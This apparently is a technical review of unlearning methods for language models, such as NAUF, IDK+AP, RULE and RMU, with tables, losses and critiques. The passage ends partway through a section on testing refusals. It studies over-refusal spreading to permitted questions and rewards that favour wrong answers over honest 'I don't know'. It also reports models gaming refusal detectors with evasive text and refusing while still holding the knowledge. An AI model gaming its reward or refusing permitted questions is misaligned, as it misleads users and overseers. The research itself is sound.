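The sets with a tilde contain extra questions that Liu and colleagues create by swapping names, a method they call contrastive data augmentation. For a person in the forget set, they take a question about somebody else and insert the protected name. For example, "What is Robert Burns's nationality?" becomes "What is Darrell Hammond's nationality?", and the target is a refusal to discuss Hammond. For a person in the retain set, they swap names in the same way, but the target is the original model's reply. This trains the model to answer or refuse similar questions depending on the person named.

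The extra data are easy to make, but nobody checks whether the retain answers are correct. If the original model invents an award for a film director, unlearning trains the model to repeat it.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues built RETURN, a dataset of 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages and 20 questions about each. They kept the 466 people whom Llama 3 8B knew best and put a tenth of them in the forget set. They used half of each person's questions for training and half for testing, so the model had to refuse new questions about a protected person. In the table, the forget score is the percentage of its original forget-set accuracy that the model lost, and the retain score is the percentage of its original retain-set accuracy that it kept.

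| Training on forget questions | Retain term | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Ordinary | 89.7 | 60.6 |
| "I don't know" | KL penalty | 96.2 | 52.0 |
| IdkPO | Ordinary | 32.1 | 81.4 |
| Named refusals only | Ordinary | 70.7 | 75.7 |
| Named refusals only | KL penalty | 94.4 | 63.8 |
| Named refusals and swapped names (NAUF) | Ordinary | 81.1 | 76.3 |
| Named refusals and swapped names (NAUF) | KL penalty | 93.7 | 67.8 |

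Naming the person reduced the damage to retained knowledge with either retain term. With ordinary retain training, it also made the model refuse fewer of the questions it should have refused, and swapping names restored about half of the lost refusals. NAUF with the KL penalty had the best average of the two scores, 80.8, compared with 75.1 for the best older method. But it still lost about a third of the model's accuracy on people it was supposed to remember.

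A model learns which names to refuse from the retain examples. Putting the name in the refusal isn't enough by itself, because the model can learn to copy whatever name appears in the question, and that rule applies to everyone. When Liu and colleagues removed the retain term, NAUF scored 100 on forgetting but 0.06 on retention, while the stock reply scored 3.2 on retention.

The number of retain examples therefore matters a great deal. Like Maini and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used only as many retain examples in each pass as there were forget examples. With the KL penalty and a forget set of 1% of the people, or about five, the retain score was 28.5 for NAUF and 22.9 for the stock reply. With 5%, the scores were 67.6 and 26.2. Under the same rule, a request from one person, like Okell's, would come with even fewer retain examples. The developer could use more, but training would take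 more compute.

The results for IdkPO are harder to explain because they conflict. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with it forgot little and kept most of its knowledge. In a similar test on the same Llama 3 model, with 400 questions about 20 real people, Yuan and colleagues found that the trained model refused almost everything. One difference is that Yuan and colleagues used the model's own replies as the answers to forget, while Liu and colleagues used short answers written by GPT-4. Neither team tested whether this matters.

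NAUF also leaves two kinds of error that its scores don't measure. It trains the model to refuse every question about a person, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish harmful details from harmless ones. The retain set contains only other celebrities, so the test has few questions about the protected person's family or colleagues.

Users may also leave the name out. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) tested several other unlearning methods with nicknames, descriptions and clues about relationships. Some of the resulting models were still close to the original model when the usual name was missing. It didn't test NAUF, but a refusal that depends on recognizing "Tomasin Okell" could easily fail when a user asks about "the potter who won that lawsuit".

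### Keeping the answer ahead of the refusal

Yuan and colleagues keep the stock reply and change the retain term. Their answer-preservation (AP) loss takes a retain question with its right answer $y$, draws a refusal $y'$ from the same list, and compares their probabilities:

$$L_{\text{AP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r,\; y'\in D_{\text{idk}}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

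IDK+AP combines the forget term of IDK fine-tuning with the AP loss, which is its only retain term. It needs the same data as IDK fine-tuning and no copy of the original model. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares it to DPO because it trains the model to favor the refusal on forget questions and the normal answer on retain questions.

The gradient pushes the refusal down and the right answer up, both with the weight

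$$W = \frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

Suppose somebody asks who runs the pottery next to Okell's. The original model gives the reference answer, word for word, with a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest over other wordings. Refusal training then moves probability from those other wordings to a refusal. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the two kinds of retain training respond like this:

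| | Before | After refusals spread |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the refusal | 0.000001 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary retain loss | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AP loss | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| AP weight $W$ | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The refusal is now the most likely reply, but the ordinary retain loss hasn't changed because it depends only on the reference answer. The AP loss has almost tripled, and its push against the refusal has more than doubled.

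Another weakness of the AP loss is that it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If both fell to a tenth of their original values, to 0.04 and 0.0000001, the AP loss would stay at 2.4, while the ordinary loss would rise from 0.92 to 3.22. IDK+AP therefore protects retain questions better against refusals than against wrong answers.

On TOFU, replacing ordinary retain training with the AP loss prevented the collapse in utility.

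| Method | Utility, 1% task | Utility, 5% task | Utility, 10% task | Forget efficacy, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK fine-tuning, ordinary retain term | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| IdkPO, ordinary retain term | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| IDK+AP | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| IdkPO with the AP loss | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The test on real people was harder in that Yuan and colleagues trained on 20 people as the retain set and measured utility on a different 20. IDK fine-tuning and IdkPO both scored 0.00 on utility. IDK+AP scored 0.53, compared with 0.61 for the original model, and its forget efficacy matched that of IDK fine-tuning. The remaining errors on these people include wrong answers as well as refusals. The share of replies that supported the reference answer fell from 63% to 44%.

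Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of short general-knowledge questions, also fell, from 51% to 34% with IDK+AP and to 25% with IDK fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues suspect the format is the cause, since TriviaQA's short questions and answers look like those in the forget set. With LoRA, IDK+AP scored 47% on TriviaQA and kept its utility and forget efficacy, so the drop may come partly from changing too many parameters.

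IDK+AP also weakens under repeated deletion requests. Yuan and colleagues removed 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors in each of nine rounds, and by the end the utility of IDK+AP had fallen almost to zero. The model still answered questions about the remaining authors well but did badly on real authors and facts about the world. With fewer retain examples left, the model could easily keep their answers much more probable than the refusal, which would make $W$ small and the protection weak. When Yuan and colleagues added unrelated general instructions to keep the retain set at 2,000 examples, most of the drop in the last rounds disappeared.

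The largest remaining error is on the forget set. After IDK+AP on the 10% task, the tokens of the forgotten answers still had an average probability of 0.70. The model refuses at the start of its reply, but the loss does little to remove the answer that would have followed. Gu and colleagues later tested IDK+AP on hazardous biology and found that the model often refused but still had high accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same material.

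IDK+AP was also slow to train in their tests, taking 211 minutes compared with 4 for RMU. It needs questions and answers, so they first had a reasoning model turn the scientific papers into that form. In their preliminary experiments, plain IDK fine-tuning linked "I don't know" to particular patterns in a question and often failed when they reworded it. The same training can therefore make a model refuse too many retain questions and too few reworded forget questions.

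### Choosing harder retain examples

Liu et al. and Yuan et al. mostly took their retain examples from whatever people were available. Newer work looks for the questions a model is most likely to start refusing by mistake. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close each retain example was to the forget set in the model's internal states, and found that accuracy, measured by ROUGE-L, fell most on the closest examples. Its method therefore draws nearby examples more often during training. For Okell, that would mean more questions about other potters and fewer about the Eiffel Tower.

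*Unlearning That Lasts* gives the best evidence that such examples help. It trained a model to reply "No idea" to the forget questions, with a retain set of questions on neighbouring topics. Afterwards the model refused few of the retain questions, and for 88% of them it refused none of ten wordings. Forgetting was also complete when the target reply was "Don't know that", so it doesn't depend on one phrase. Training on a stock reply therefore need not make the model refuse many other questions, at least not the retain questions used in training, when those are close enough to the forget set. The method also uses a different loss, which may explain part of the result.

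The successor to IDK+AP, introduced in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), also trains the model to refuse after it has seen part of the original answer. With IDK+AP, the first few words of an answer may be enough to make the model produce the rest. The retain term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. In the paper's own tests, the method had the best balance of forgetting and retained performance, though a higher learning rate still improved forgetting at the expense of retained knowledge.

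A user may also put a permitted question and a forbidden one in the same message. *SEPS* (2025) found that models trained to refuse did well on the first question but struggled with later ones. Its remedy, MP-IDK, trains on prompts that contain one question of each kind, in both orders. The target is the right answer for the permitted question and "I don't know" for the forbidden one. After this training, the model answered the permitted question and refused the forbidden one whichever came first. These prompts directly teach the model which questions to refuse, because it has to answer one and refuse the other in the same reply.

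Developers can also limit refusals after training. In models that handle images as well as text, *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026) found that a refusal module trained only on forget examples also made the model refuse inputs that partly resembled the forgotten concepts. The paper's method scores each new input from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the forgotten concepts and scales the module's effect by that score. This helps only if the score distinguishes forget questions from boundary questions.

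Chen, Hao and colleagues change the gradients instead. They find the few directions in which training on harmful requests mostly moves the parameters, then remove those directions from the gradients of harmless requests that resemble them. A second loss pushes the model's internal states for the two groups apart. This improved over-refusal results by up to 14% in relative terms over the next-best method, with a small gain in safety. A developer could try the same for unlearning, but would first need a set of boundary questions with correct answers, which the methods of Liu and Yuan and their colleagues lack.

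## Can reinforcement learning on similar but permitted questions reduce needless refusals?

Refusal training on fixed examples needs a written target for every question, and the refusals tend to spread to questions that only look like the forbidden ones. RULE, introduced by Zhang, Jin and colleagues in 2025, uses reinforcement learning for most of its training. The model writes its own replies, a simple program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some of the training questions are forbidden and some are permitted, but they are worded almost identically, so the model can only score well by attending to the differences between them.

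### How RULE works

RULE starts with ordinary refusal training. For each celebrity in RWKU, Zhang, Jin and colleagues take questions about that person and have GPT-4o mini rewrite some of them as fill-in-the-blank sentences. They train the model to reply to both kinds with a refusal that names the person, such as "I don't know the answer about Stephen King." This warm start is needed because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already gives sometimes, and a model that knows the answer hardly ever refuses.

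In the second step, GPT-4o mini produces the boundary questions by rewriting each forget question to be about another well-known person, while keeping its style, structure and length. For example, a question about the title of King's first published novel becomes one about the title of J.K. Rowling's. Liu and colleagues also swapped names in NAUF, but they trained the model to reproduce a fixed reply to each new question.

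Swapping names works only if the model should answer the new question, which is a reasonable assumption when the question is about a novelist's first book. But swapping the name in a question about Tomasin Okell's email address would produce a request for somebody else's email address, which the model shouldn't answer either. A developer would have to build Okell's boundary questions from public facts.

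The last step is the reinforcement learning, on a mixture of forget and boundary questions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tried three algorithms, and report most of their results for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes $k$ replies to the same question, and GRPO turns their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

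Here std is the standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Four replies with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

The other two algorithms, PPO and Reinforce++, differ mainly in what they compare a reply with. PPO uses an estimate of the reward to expect at that point, and Reinforce++ uses every reply in the batch. All three include a small KL penalty that keeps the model near its state after the warm start. The model already refuses too often in that state, so the penalty slightly counteracts the correction that the boundary questions are meant to make.

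### What earns a reward

The reward has two parts for each type of question. Write $D_b$ for the set of boundary questions, and $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For question $x$ and reply $y$,

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\mathbb{I}[y \text{ is a refusal}]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{I}[y \text{ names the person}], & x\in D_f\\[4pt] \beta\,\mathbb{I}[y \text{ is not a refusal}]+(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{I}[\text{ROUGE-L}(y,y^{*})>\tau], & x\in D_b\end{cases}$$

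The reference answer $y^{*}$ comes from the original model, and $\tau$ is a threshold for how closely the reply must match it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues set both weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to 0.5, which gives these rewards:

| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| King's first novel (forget) | I can't help with questions about Stephen King. | 1 |
| | I don't know. | 0.5 |
| | Stephen King's first published novel was *Carrie*. | 0.5 |
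| | It was *Carrie*. | 0 |
| Rowling's first novel (boundary) | J.K. Rowling's first published novel was *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. | 1 |
| | It was *The Casual Vacancy*. | 0.5 |
| | I don't know. | 0 |

On the forget question, a full leak that mentions King gets the same reward as an honest "I don't know". Training can therefore make a leak more likely whenever the other replies in its group score lower. This may help explain why the warm start matters so much. Without it, nearly every reply would contain the right answer and the replies would differ mostly in whether they mention King by name, so GRPO would teach the model to say the name.

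The boundary half of the reward can also train the model to give wrong answers. For a question about Rowling, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0.5, and a refusal, including an admission of ignorance, earns 0. If a group contains one right answer, one wrong answer and two refusals, the average reward is 0.375. The wrong answer therefore has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. Refusals should be common in these groups after the warm start, which makes wrong answers more likely to score above average.

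A model that is unsure about a boundary question therefore does best by guessing. If one guess in ten is right, guessing earns 0.55 on average. Even if the original model admitted it didn't know the answer, repeating that admission earns 0.5 for matching the reference, and a false answer earns the same 0.5 for not being a refusal. These rewards push the model towards hallucination on the questions meant to prevent over-abstention.

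The program that recognizes refusals checks replies against a list of text patterns. This takes little compute and gives consistent results, but it can easily misclassify replies. It counts any reply containing "not sure" as a refusal, so "I'm not sure, but I think Stephen King's first published novel was *Carrie*" earns the full reward. It also matches "doesn't have", so a correct answer that says a person doesn't have children counts as a refusal. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that the patterns agreed with human labels on over 95% of the training replies they sampled. Even so, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, so a kind of reply that is wrongly rewarded can become common even if it is rare at first.

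### What RULE achieved on RWKU

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested RULE on Llama 3 8B. The table's forget score is the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answers and the true answers, averaged over fill-in-the-blank sentences, plain questions and adversarial prompts. Lower is better. The neighbour score is the same overlap on RWKU's neighbour questions, where higher is better. Naturalness combines a GPT judge's ratings of readability, helpfulness and truthfulness on forget questions. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model.

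| Training | Forget score | Naturalness | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 68.8 | 27.0 | 81.4 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 45.4 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 30.5 | 76.5 |
| Warm start only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| RULE with PPO | 27.4 | 86.0 | 73.9 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 81.6 | 64.2 |

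RULE forgets far more than the older methods while using about 12% as many tokens of forget data and 8% as many of retain data. Its replies also read much better. But the neighbour score, which should reveal needless refusals, fell from 87.6 to 77.4 after the warm start, then slightly further to 73.7 after GRPO, the stage meant to correct over-refusal.

That comparison is a little unfair to RULE, because the reinforcement learning also made the model forget much more. The warm start lowered the neighbour score by about half a point for each point it took off the forget score. The whole procedure, including GRPO, lowered it by a little over a quarter of a point, which is much better than refusal training alone but about the same as SimNPO's 0.30. Compared with SimNPO, RULE forgets more at a similar rate of loss on the neighbour score, and its replies are readable.

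The neighbour score doesn't separate refusals from errors, because ROUGE-L falls both when the model says "I don't know" about Rowling and when it names the wrong book. The reward is higher for a wrong answer than for a refusal, so some of the 13.9 points lost may well come from new false answers. Counting refusals on the neighbour questions would settle this, and it would measure the needless refusals that RULE was designed to reduce.

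RULE made the model much better at refusing the kind of question it practised on, but its lead over plain NPO also disappears on adversarial prompts. On plain questions, the GRPO model scored 16.8 and NPO scored 39.0 (lower is better). On adversarial prompts, they scored 38.3 and 35.3, although NPO's low score came partly from broken text.

According to the abstract, RULE beats existing methods by up to 17.5% on forgetting and 16.3% on naturalness. Both figures are differences in points, and they come from different models. The forgetting figure is the gap between SimNPO and RULE with Reinforce++, which had the worst neighbour score in the comparison. The naturalness figure is the gap between NPO with the KL penalty and RULE with GRPO. A developer who chooses GRPO gets a forgetting lead of 12.4 points, and one who chooses Reinforce++ gets a naturalness lead of 8.8 points.

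The naturalness score also needs careful interpretation because the judge's instructions closely match RULE's reward. The judge gives full marks for helpfulness to a refusal that mentions Stephen King and the lowest mark to "I don't know." It also treats "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" as completely truthful. Under the honesty standards of Gu and Chen and their colleagues, that reply is true only if the model has lost the knowledge.

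### Is the trade-off "Pareto optimal"?

The paper's title claims "forget-retain Pareto optimality". A method is Pareto optimal if no other method does at least as well on both measures and better on one. RULE with PPO and RULE with Reinforce++ pass this test, but it is easy to pass. Nine of the fourteen models in the main comparison pass on the forget and neighbour scores, including the original model, which has forgotten nothing and therefore has the best neighbour score. RULE with GRPO fails because PPO beats it by 0.3 on one score and 0.2 on the other, but these differences are too small to be meaningful.

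Every older method in the comparison kept a higher neighbour score than any version of RULE. A developer who can't accept a score below 75 would have to choose one of the older methods. RULE can fairly be said to extend the range of available trade-offs, but the claim that it forgets without compromising the model's usefulness is too strong.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also compare the methods using checkpoints throughout training. They set a minimum neighbour score, plot the results that stay above it, and measure the area under each method's curve. RULE has the largest area at every minimum from 0.4 to 0.7. But gradient ascent and SimNPO have no area once the minimum reaches 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with the main results, where both finish above 0.75.

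GRPO preserved general ability better than knowledge of the neighbours. Reasoning, factual accuracy and fluency all rose very slightly. RWKU measures truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. GRPO raised the score on it from 36.4 to 50.5, while gradient ascent and NPO left it almost unchanged. Zhang, Jin and colleagues take GRPO's gain as a sign that the model has learned to refuse honestly when it doesn't know.

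This result would be encouraging because the reward doesn't target truthfulness in general. But a simpler explanation is that the model became more cautious about everything, which helps on a test full of traps and hurts on ordinary questions about neighbours. Both scores moved as we would expect if this were true. The comparison also omits the model after the warm start, so the gain could come entirely from the refusal training.

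A repeat of the main test on Llama 3.1 8B gave weaker results, with a forget score of 33.9 and a neighbour score of 68.9. The repeat is weak evidence of how RULE compares with the alternatives on that model, because the rows for the original model and all the older methods are identical to those for Llama 3. These rows contain about fifty numbers, and two different models are very unlikely to produce the same ones.

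### Which parts of RULE do the work

Zhang, Jin and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, using GRPO throughout.

| Version | Forget score | Naturalness | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| No warm start | 71.4 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Temporary instruction to refuse, no warm start | 44.2 | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| No boundary questions | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

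Without the warm start, the model hardly forgot anything. In the third version, the model wrote its first replies with an instruction to refuse questions about the target, and the instruction was then left out of training. This helped, but much less than the warm start.

Without boundary questions, the model refused almost everything, and its neighbour score collapsed to 23.6. This is the best evidence in the paper that similar but permitted questions limit the spread of refusals. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test replaced the boundary questions with questions about another person from the forget set. One description calls these "rejection targets", which implies that the model had to refuse them, but another says that the model was supposed to retain the information. If the model had to refuse questions about two people and had no questions it was supposed to answer, a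 collapse is unsurprising.

This list lacks a comparison with ordinary training, as in NAUF, on the same boundary questions and reference answers. That comparison is needed to justify the reinforcement learning, because the gains could come from well-chosen questions, and a method that needs less compute might do as well.

A theorem in the paper's appendix defines a model's risk as the chance that it answers a forget question plus the chance that it refuses a permitted one, and derives an upper limit on that risk for RULE and for ordinary refusal training. The limit for refusal training includes a term of 1, because a model that has seen no permitted questions might refuse all of them. RULE's limit has a smaller term in its place. Comparing upper limits doesn't show which risk is lower. The comparison also assumes that refusal training includes no permitted questions, so the theorem is more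 an argument for training on boundary questions than for reinforcement learning.

### Different rewards can produce the same score

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) independently examined how much depends on the reward. They used GRPO on RWKU with four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and changed only the reward and the starting point. They didn't test RULE's own reward, and they trained only on questions related to the person to forget. After training, a separate language model labelled replies to new questions about the same people.

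The table shows the medians for three of the rewards on the 3-billion-parameter model, after a warm start on broad, on-topic answers. A reply could receive more than one label.

| What the reward favours | Change in RWKU forget score | Useful broad answers | Replies that leak the meaning | Refusals or avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden words | −0.32 | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| No forbidden words and no refusal | −0.22 | 95% | 45% | 33% |
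| Refusal | −0.26 | 7% | 0% | 100% |

The model that refuses everything behaves nothing like the other two, although the benchmark makes it look like a compromise between them. The model that avoids refusals gives useful answers but still reveals facts it was meant to forget nearly half the time. RWKU's forget score falls in every case because it measures only overlap with the true answer.

A fourth reward used a language model as the judge and favoured useful answers about the wider topic that revealed nothing specific to the person. It did best, with the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models giving useful broad answers about 98% of the time and leaking information about 2% of the time. Many of these replies were also labelled as refusal or avoidance, but that label includes steering away from the specific question, which this reward encourages. Asked about Okell, such a model might describe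 how potters usually sell their work. Like ReLearn, but through reinforcement learning, this method teaches vague answers that can confuse users.

The results support RULE's use of a warm start. With the judge-based reward and no warm start, training worked in five runs with the smallest model, two with the next size, one with the 3-billion-parameter model and none with the largest. A larger model is more certain of the right answer, so all the replies in a group tend to contain it, and GRPO has no difference between replies to learn from. In trial runs with the forbidden-words reward, sampling 32 replies per question instead of 8 didn't help.

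Some models also earned the reward without the intended behaviour. When the reward penalized refusals, some wrote general remarks about AI policy, which the automatic detector accepted as answers but the independent judge identified as avoidance. When the reward favoured refusals, some of the largest models produced short fragments that the detector misclassified as refusals. RULE uses a similar automatic test for refusals, so models could exploit it in similar ways.

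### Rewarding single words

RULE gives one score to the whole reply, although only a few words may carry the forgotten fact. In "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the title gives anything away. The method in *What Should LLMs Forget* gives each token its own reward. Ideally, the reward for token $v$ would be

$$r(v) = -\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_R(v)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(v)$ and $\pi_R(v)$ are the probabilities that the current model and the retrained reference model give to that token at that point in the reply. If the current model gives *Carrie* a probability of 0.90 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the reward is about −4.5. The reference model isn't available, so the method keeps only the sign. On forget questions, tokens that carry the fact earn −1 and tokens that belong to a refusal earn +1. Because probability taken from one token can simply move to a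 close variant, an additional term makes the model less certain at the points where the fact would appear.

On retain questions the signs are reversed, so the right fact earns points and a refusal loses them. A wrong answer contains neither, so it should earn nothing. The method therefore still rewards a wrong answer more than an honest "I don't know", though it corrects a different weakness of RULE. The paper reports that the method improves an overall forgetting score by up to 30.5% over the best earlier method, with about the same retained knowledge.

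### Replaying the hard cases

RULE's training is also inefficient. Once the model reliably refuses an easy forget question, all its replies earn about the same reward, so the advantages shrink to almost nothing. Training also uses the replies to difficult questions only once before discarding them. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReRULE, a version of RULE that stores any group of replies whose average reward falls below a threshold and later trains on stored groups alongside new ones.

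The stored replies come from an earlier version of the model, which makes this off-policy training. ReRULE corrects for the change by weighting each stored reply by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. A reply whose probability has fallen from 0.02 to 0.01 counts half as much. ReRULE also limits how large or small the weights can be, so that one old reply can't dominate an update.

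Replay should help most where many questions remain difficult. On MUSE-Books, where a model has to forget the Harry Potter novels, it must refuse to say how long Snape has taught at Hogwarts but should still name the dragon that Hagrid kept illegally. The model can't use a protected name to tell these two questions apart. Replay raised the score for retained knowledge from 46.3 to 56.2, and the model still revealed almost nothing from the forget set. When Pang, Zhang and colleagues stored replies at random instead of choosing the difficult ones, the score stayed at 46.3.

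The random control is a good test of the idea, but the starting figure of 46.3 is doubtful. Zhang, Jin and colleagues reported 55.6 for RULE on the same benchmark, using the same base model and GRPO. If their figure is right, replay gained 0.6 points. The two papers also differ widely on how helpful RULE's refusals were, at 81.4 in the first and 38.2 in the second. The papers share several authors, so the gap probably arises because RULE's results vary between runs or with its settings. Either would make a single comparison unreliable.

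The effects on RWKU were small and mixed. Replay lowered the forget score from 27.7 to 24.2 and raised the neighbour score from 73.7 to 74.1. Within the neighbour score, results rose by 3.3 points on fill-in-the-blank questions and fell by 2.5 on ordinary questions. Naturalness fell from 89.1 to 82.1, mostly because the replies became less helpful. On TOFU's 1% task, both versions passed the forget quality test at 0.165, and no other method in the comparison passed. Replay slightly reduced model utility on this task. It increased training time by 5% to 11%.

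None of this changes the reward. Replaying difficult boundary questions gives the model more practice on them, but a wrong answer still gets a higher reward than admitting ignorance.

### Refusals for models that take images

In *ASRU*, Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same two-stage plan to models that handle images as well as text. They trained the models on profiles of fictional people, each with a picture, then had the models forget 5% of the people. A typical question shows a face and asks which city the person lives in.

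Their warm start uses no written refusals. It changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a question. Guang and colleagues average the activations at one layer over questions about people the model has never seen, and again over the forget questions. The difference between the two averages is a direction $v$ that roughly stands for not knowing the person. They then solve for new values of a single matrix in that layer, so that

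$$a_{\text{new}}(x) \approx a(x) + \lambda v \ \text{ on forget questions}, \qquad a_{\text{new}}(x) \approx a(x) \ \text{ on retain questions}$$

where $a(x)$ is the original activation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. Text-only models can also learn refusals from activations in this way. Here the effect is tiny by itself. On the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, the model refused in only about 5% of its replies at the chosen strength. But if a group contains eight replies, a 5% rate puts at least one refusal in about a third of the groups, compared with 8% of groups at a rate of 1%. That is enough for GRPO to work with.

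The boundary questions come from the real retain set, about 27% of it, and not from swapped names. The reward is also different:

| Reply | On a forget question | On a boundary question |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the true answer | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses | 1 | 0 |
| Overlaps partly with the true answer | 0.5 if ROUGE-L is above 0 and below 0.4 | 0.5 if ROUGE-L is above 0.6 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

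A leak on a forget question now earns nothing, which fixes one of the flaws in RULE's reward. On a boundary question, the advantage of a wrong answer over a refusal shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, but it can easily increase again if the wrong answer is worded like the true one. For example, one profile says, "The person in the image is a software engineer." A reply that puts "marine biologist" in the same sentence shares seven of its nine words with the true answer. Its ROUGE-L score is 0.78, so it earns 0.5, as much as a wrong answer earns in RULE. On forget questions, an invented answer that shares only a word or two with the true one also earns 0.5.

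On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, Guang and colleagues report that their method produced less overlap with the forgotten answers and retained more knowledge than any of five older methods. The retention result improves on RULE, which retained less knowledge than every older method. Forgetting was still far from complete, as ROUGE-L on forget questions fell from 0.600 to 0.398, though shared sentence patterns probably account for some of the remaining overlap.

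Refusals improved a lot over the older methods, but the absolute scores are modest. GPT-4o mini rated how well each reply declined the question in context and gave 2.98 out of 5, compared with 0.68 for the best older method. Three human annotators gave 2.33, and Claude 4.5 gave 1.30. The scale can also reward false statements. Its instructions assign full marks to "This person does not work in any city as shown in the image", which reads as a claim about the person rather than a refusal.

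The ablations show what each stage contributes. Both overlap columns use ROUGE-L.

| Version | Overlap on forget questions | Overlap on retain questions | Refusal quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.600 | 0.570 | |
| Full method | 0.398 | 0.540 | 3.01 |
| No change to activations | 0.553 | 0.546 | 0.27 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.577 | 0.556 | 0.38 |
| No boundary questions | 0.225 | 0.227 | 4.18 |

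Neither stage has much effect alone, which agrees with the results for RULE. The model trained without boundary questions scores best on refusal quality and worst on retained knowledge, because the judge is given only its replies to forget questions. Choosing a model by refusal quality alone would therefore favor one that had lost most of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

Guang and colleagues also tested whether any permitted question would work by replacing half and then all of the boundary questions with samples unrelated to the task. Overlap on retain questions fell from 0.54 to 0.50 with half replaced, and to 0.30 with all replaced. Unrelated examples were therefore little better than none, and the protection came from questions that resemble those the model must refuse.

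## Does an "I don't know" after unlearning mean the knowledge is gone?

Refusal training and reinforcement learning can both make a model decline to give Tomasin Okell's email address, but neither tests whether the model has lost it. The model's "I don't know" may be true, or the model may have learned to say it while still storing the address.

Gu and colleagues examined this question for nine unlearning methods, using the hazardous biology in WMDP-Bio and two open models, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One method, IDK+AP, trains the model to refuse forget questions while keeping correct answers more likely than refusals on retain questions. Five are forms of gradient ascent, including gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO. The other three scramble the model's internal states, including RMU, the best known of the three.

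### How RMU scrambles internal states

Li and colleagues introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) together with the WMDP benchmark. Like the warm start that Guang and colleagues use, it works on the model's activations. The developer picks a layer, draws a random direction $u$, and minimizes

$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|a_\theta(t)-c\,u\big\|^2\Big]+w\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|a_\theta(t)-a_0(t)\big\|^2\Big]$$

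Here $a_\theta(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at that layer, $a_0(t)$ is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text. The forget term pushes the activations for every token of a forget text towards the same meaningless point, and the retain term keeps the activations for other texts where they were. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains that the direction $u$ stays fixed during training and $c$ sets how far the activations have to move. For example, if activations had only two numbers, with $u=(0.6, 0.8)$ and $c=6.5$, the target for every token of a forget text would be $(3.9, 5.2)$, whether the token was a comma or the name of a virus.

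*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) works out that if the training succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same vector for every question, so the next token no longer depends on the question. This explains why the model can't recall the answer. It also suggests why the model might not say "I don't know", since the loss contains no target reply.

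### Four ways to check an "I don't know"

Gu and colleagues measured whether each model admits ignorance, and whether it means it:

- The **rejection rate** is the share of about 1,200 open questions on the forgotten material that the model refuses or says it is unsure about.
- The **rejection rate after a second asking** is the share of the same questions that the model refuses and then still claims not to know.
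- The **choose-IDK rate** is the share of multiple-choice questions for which the model picks an extra, fifth option, "I don't know".
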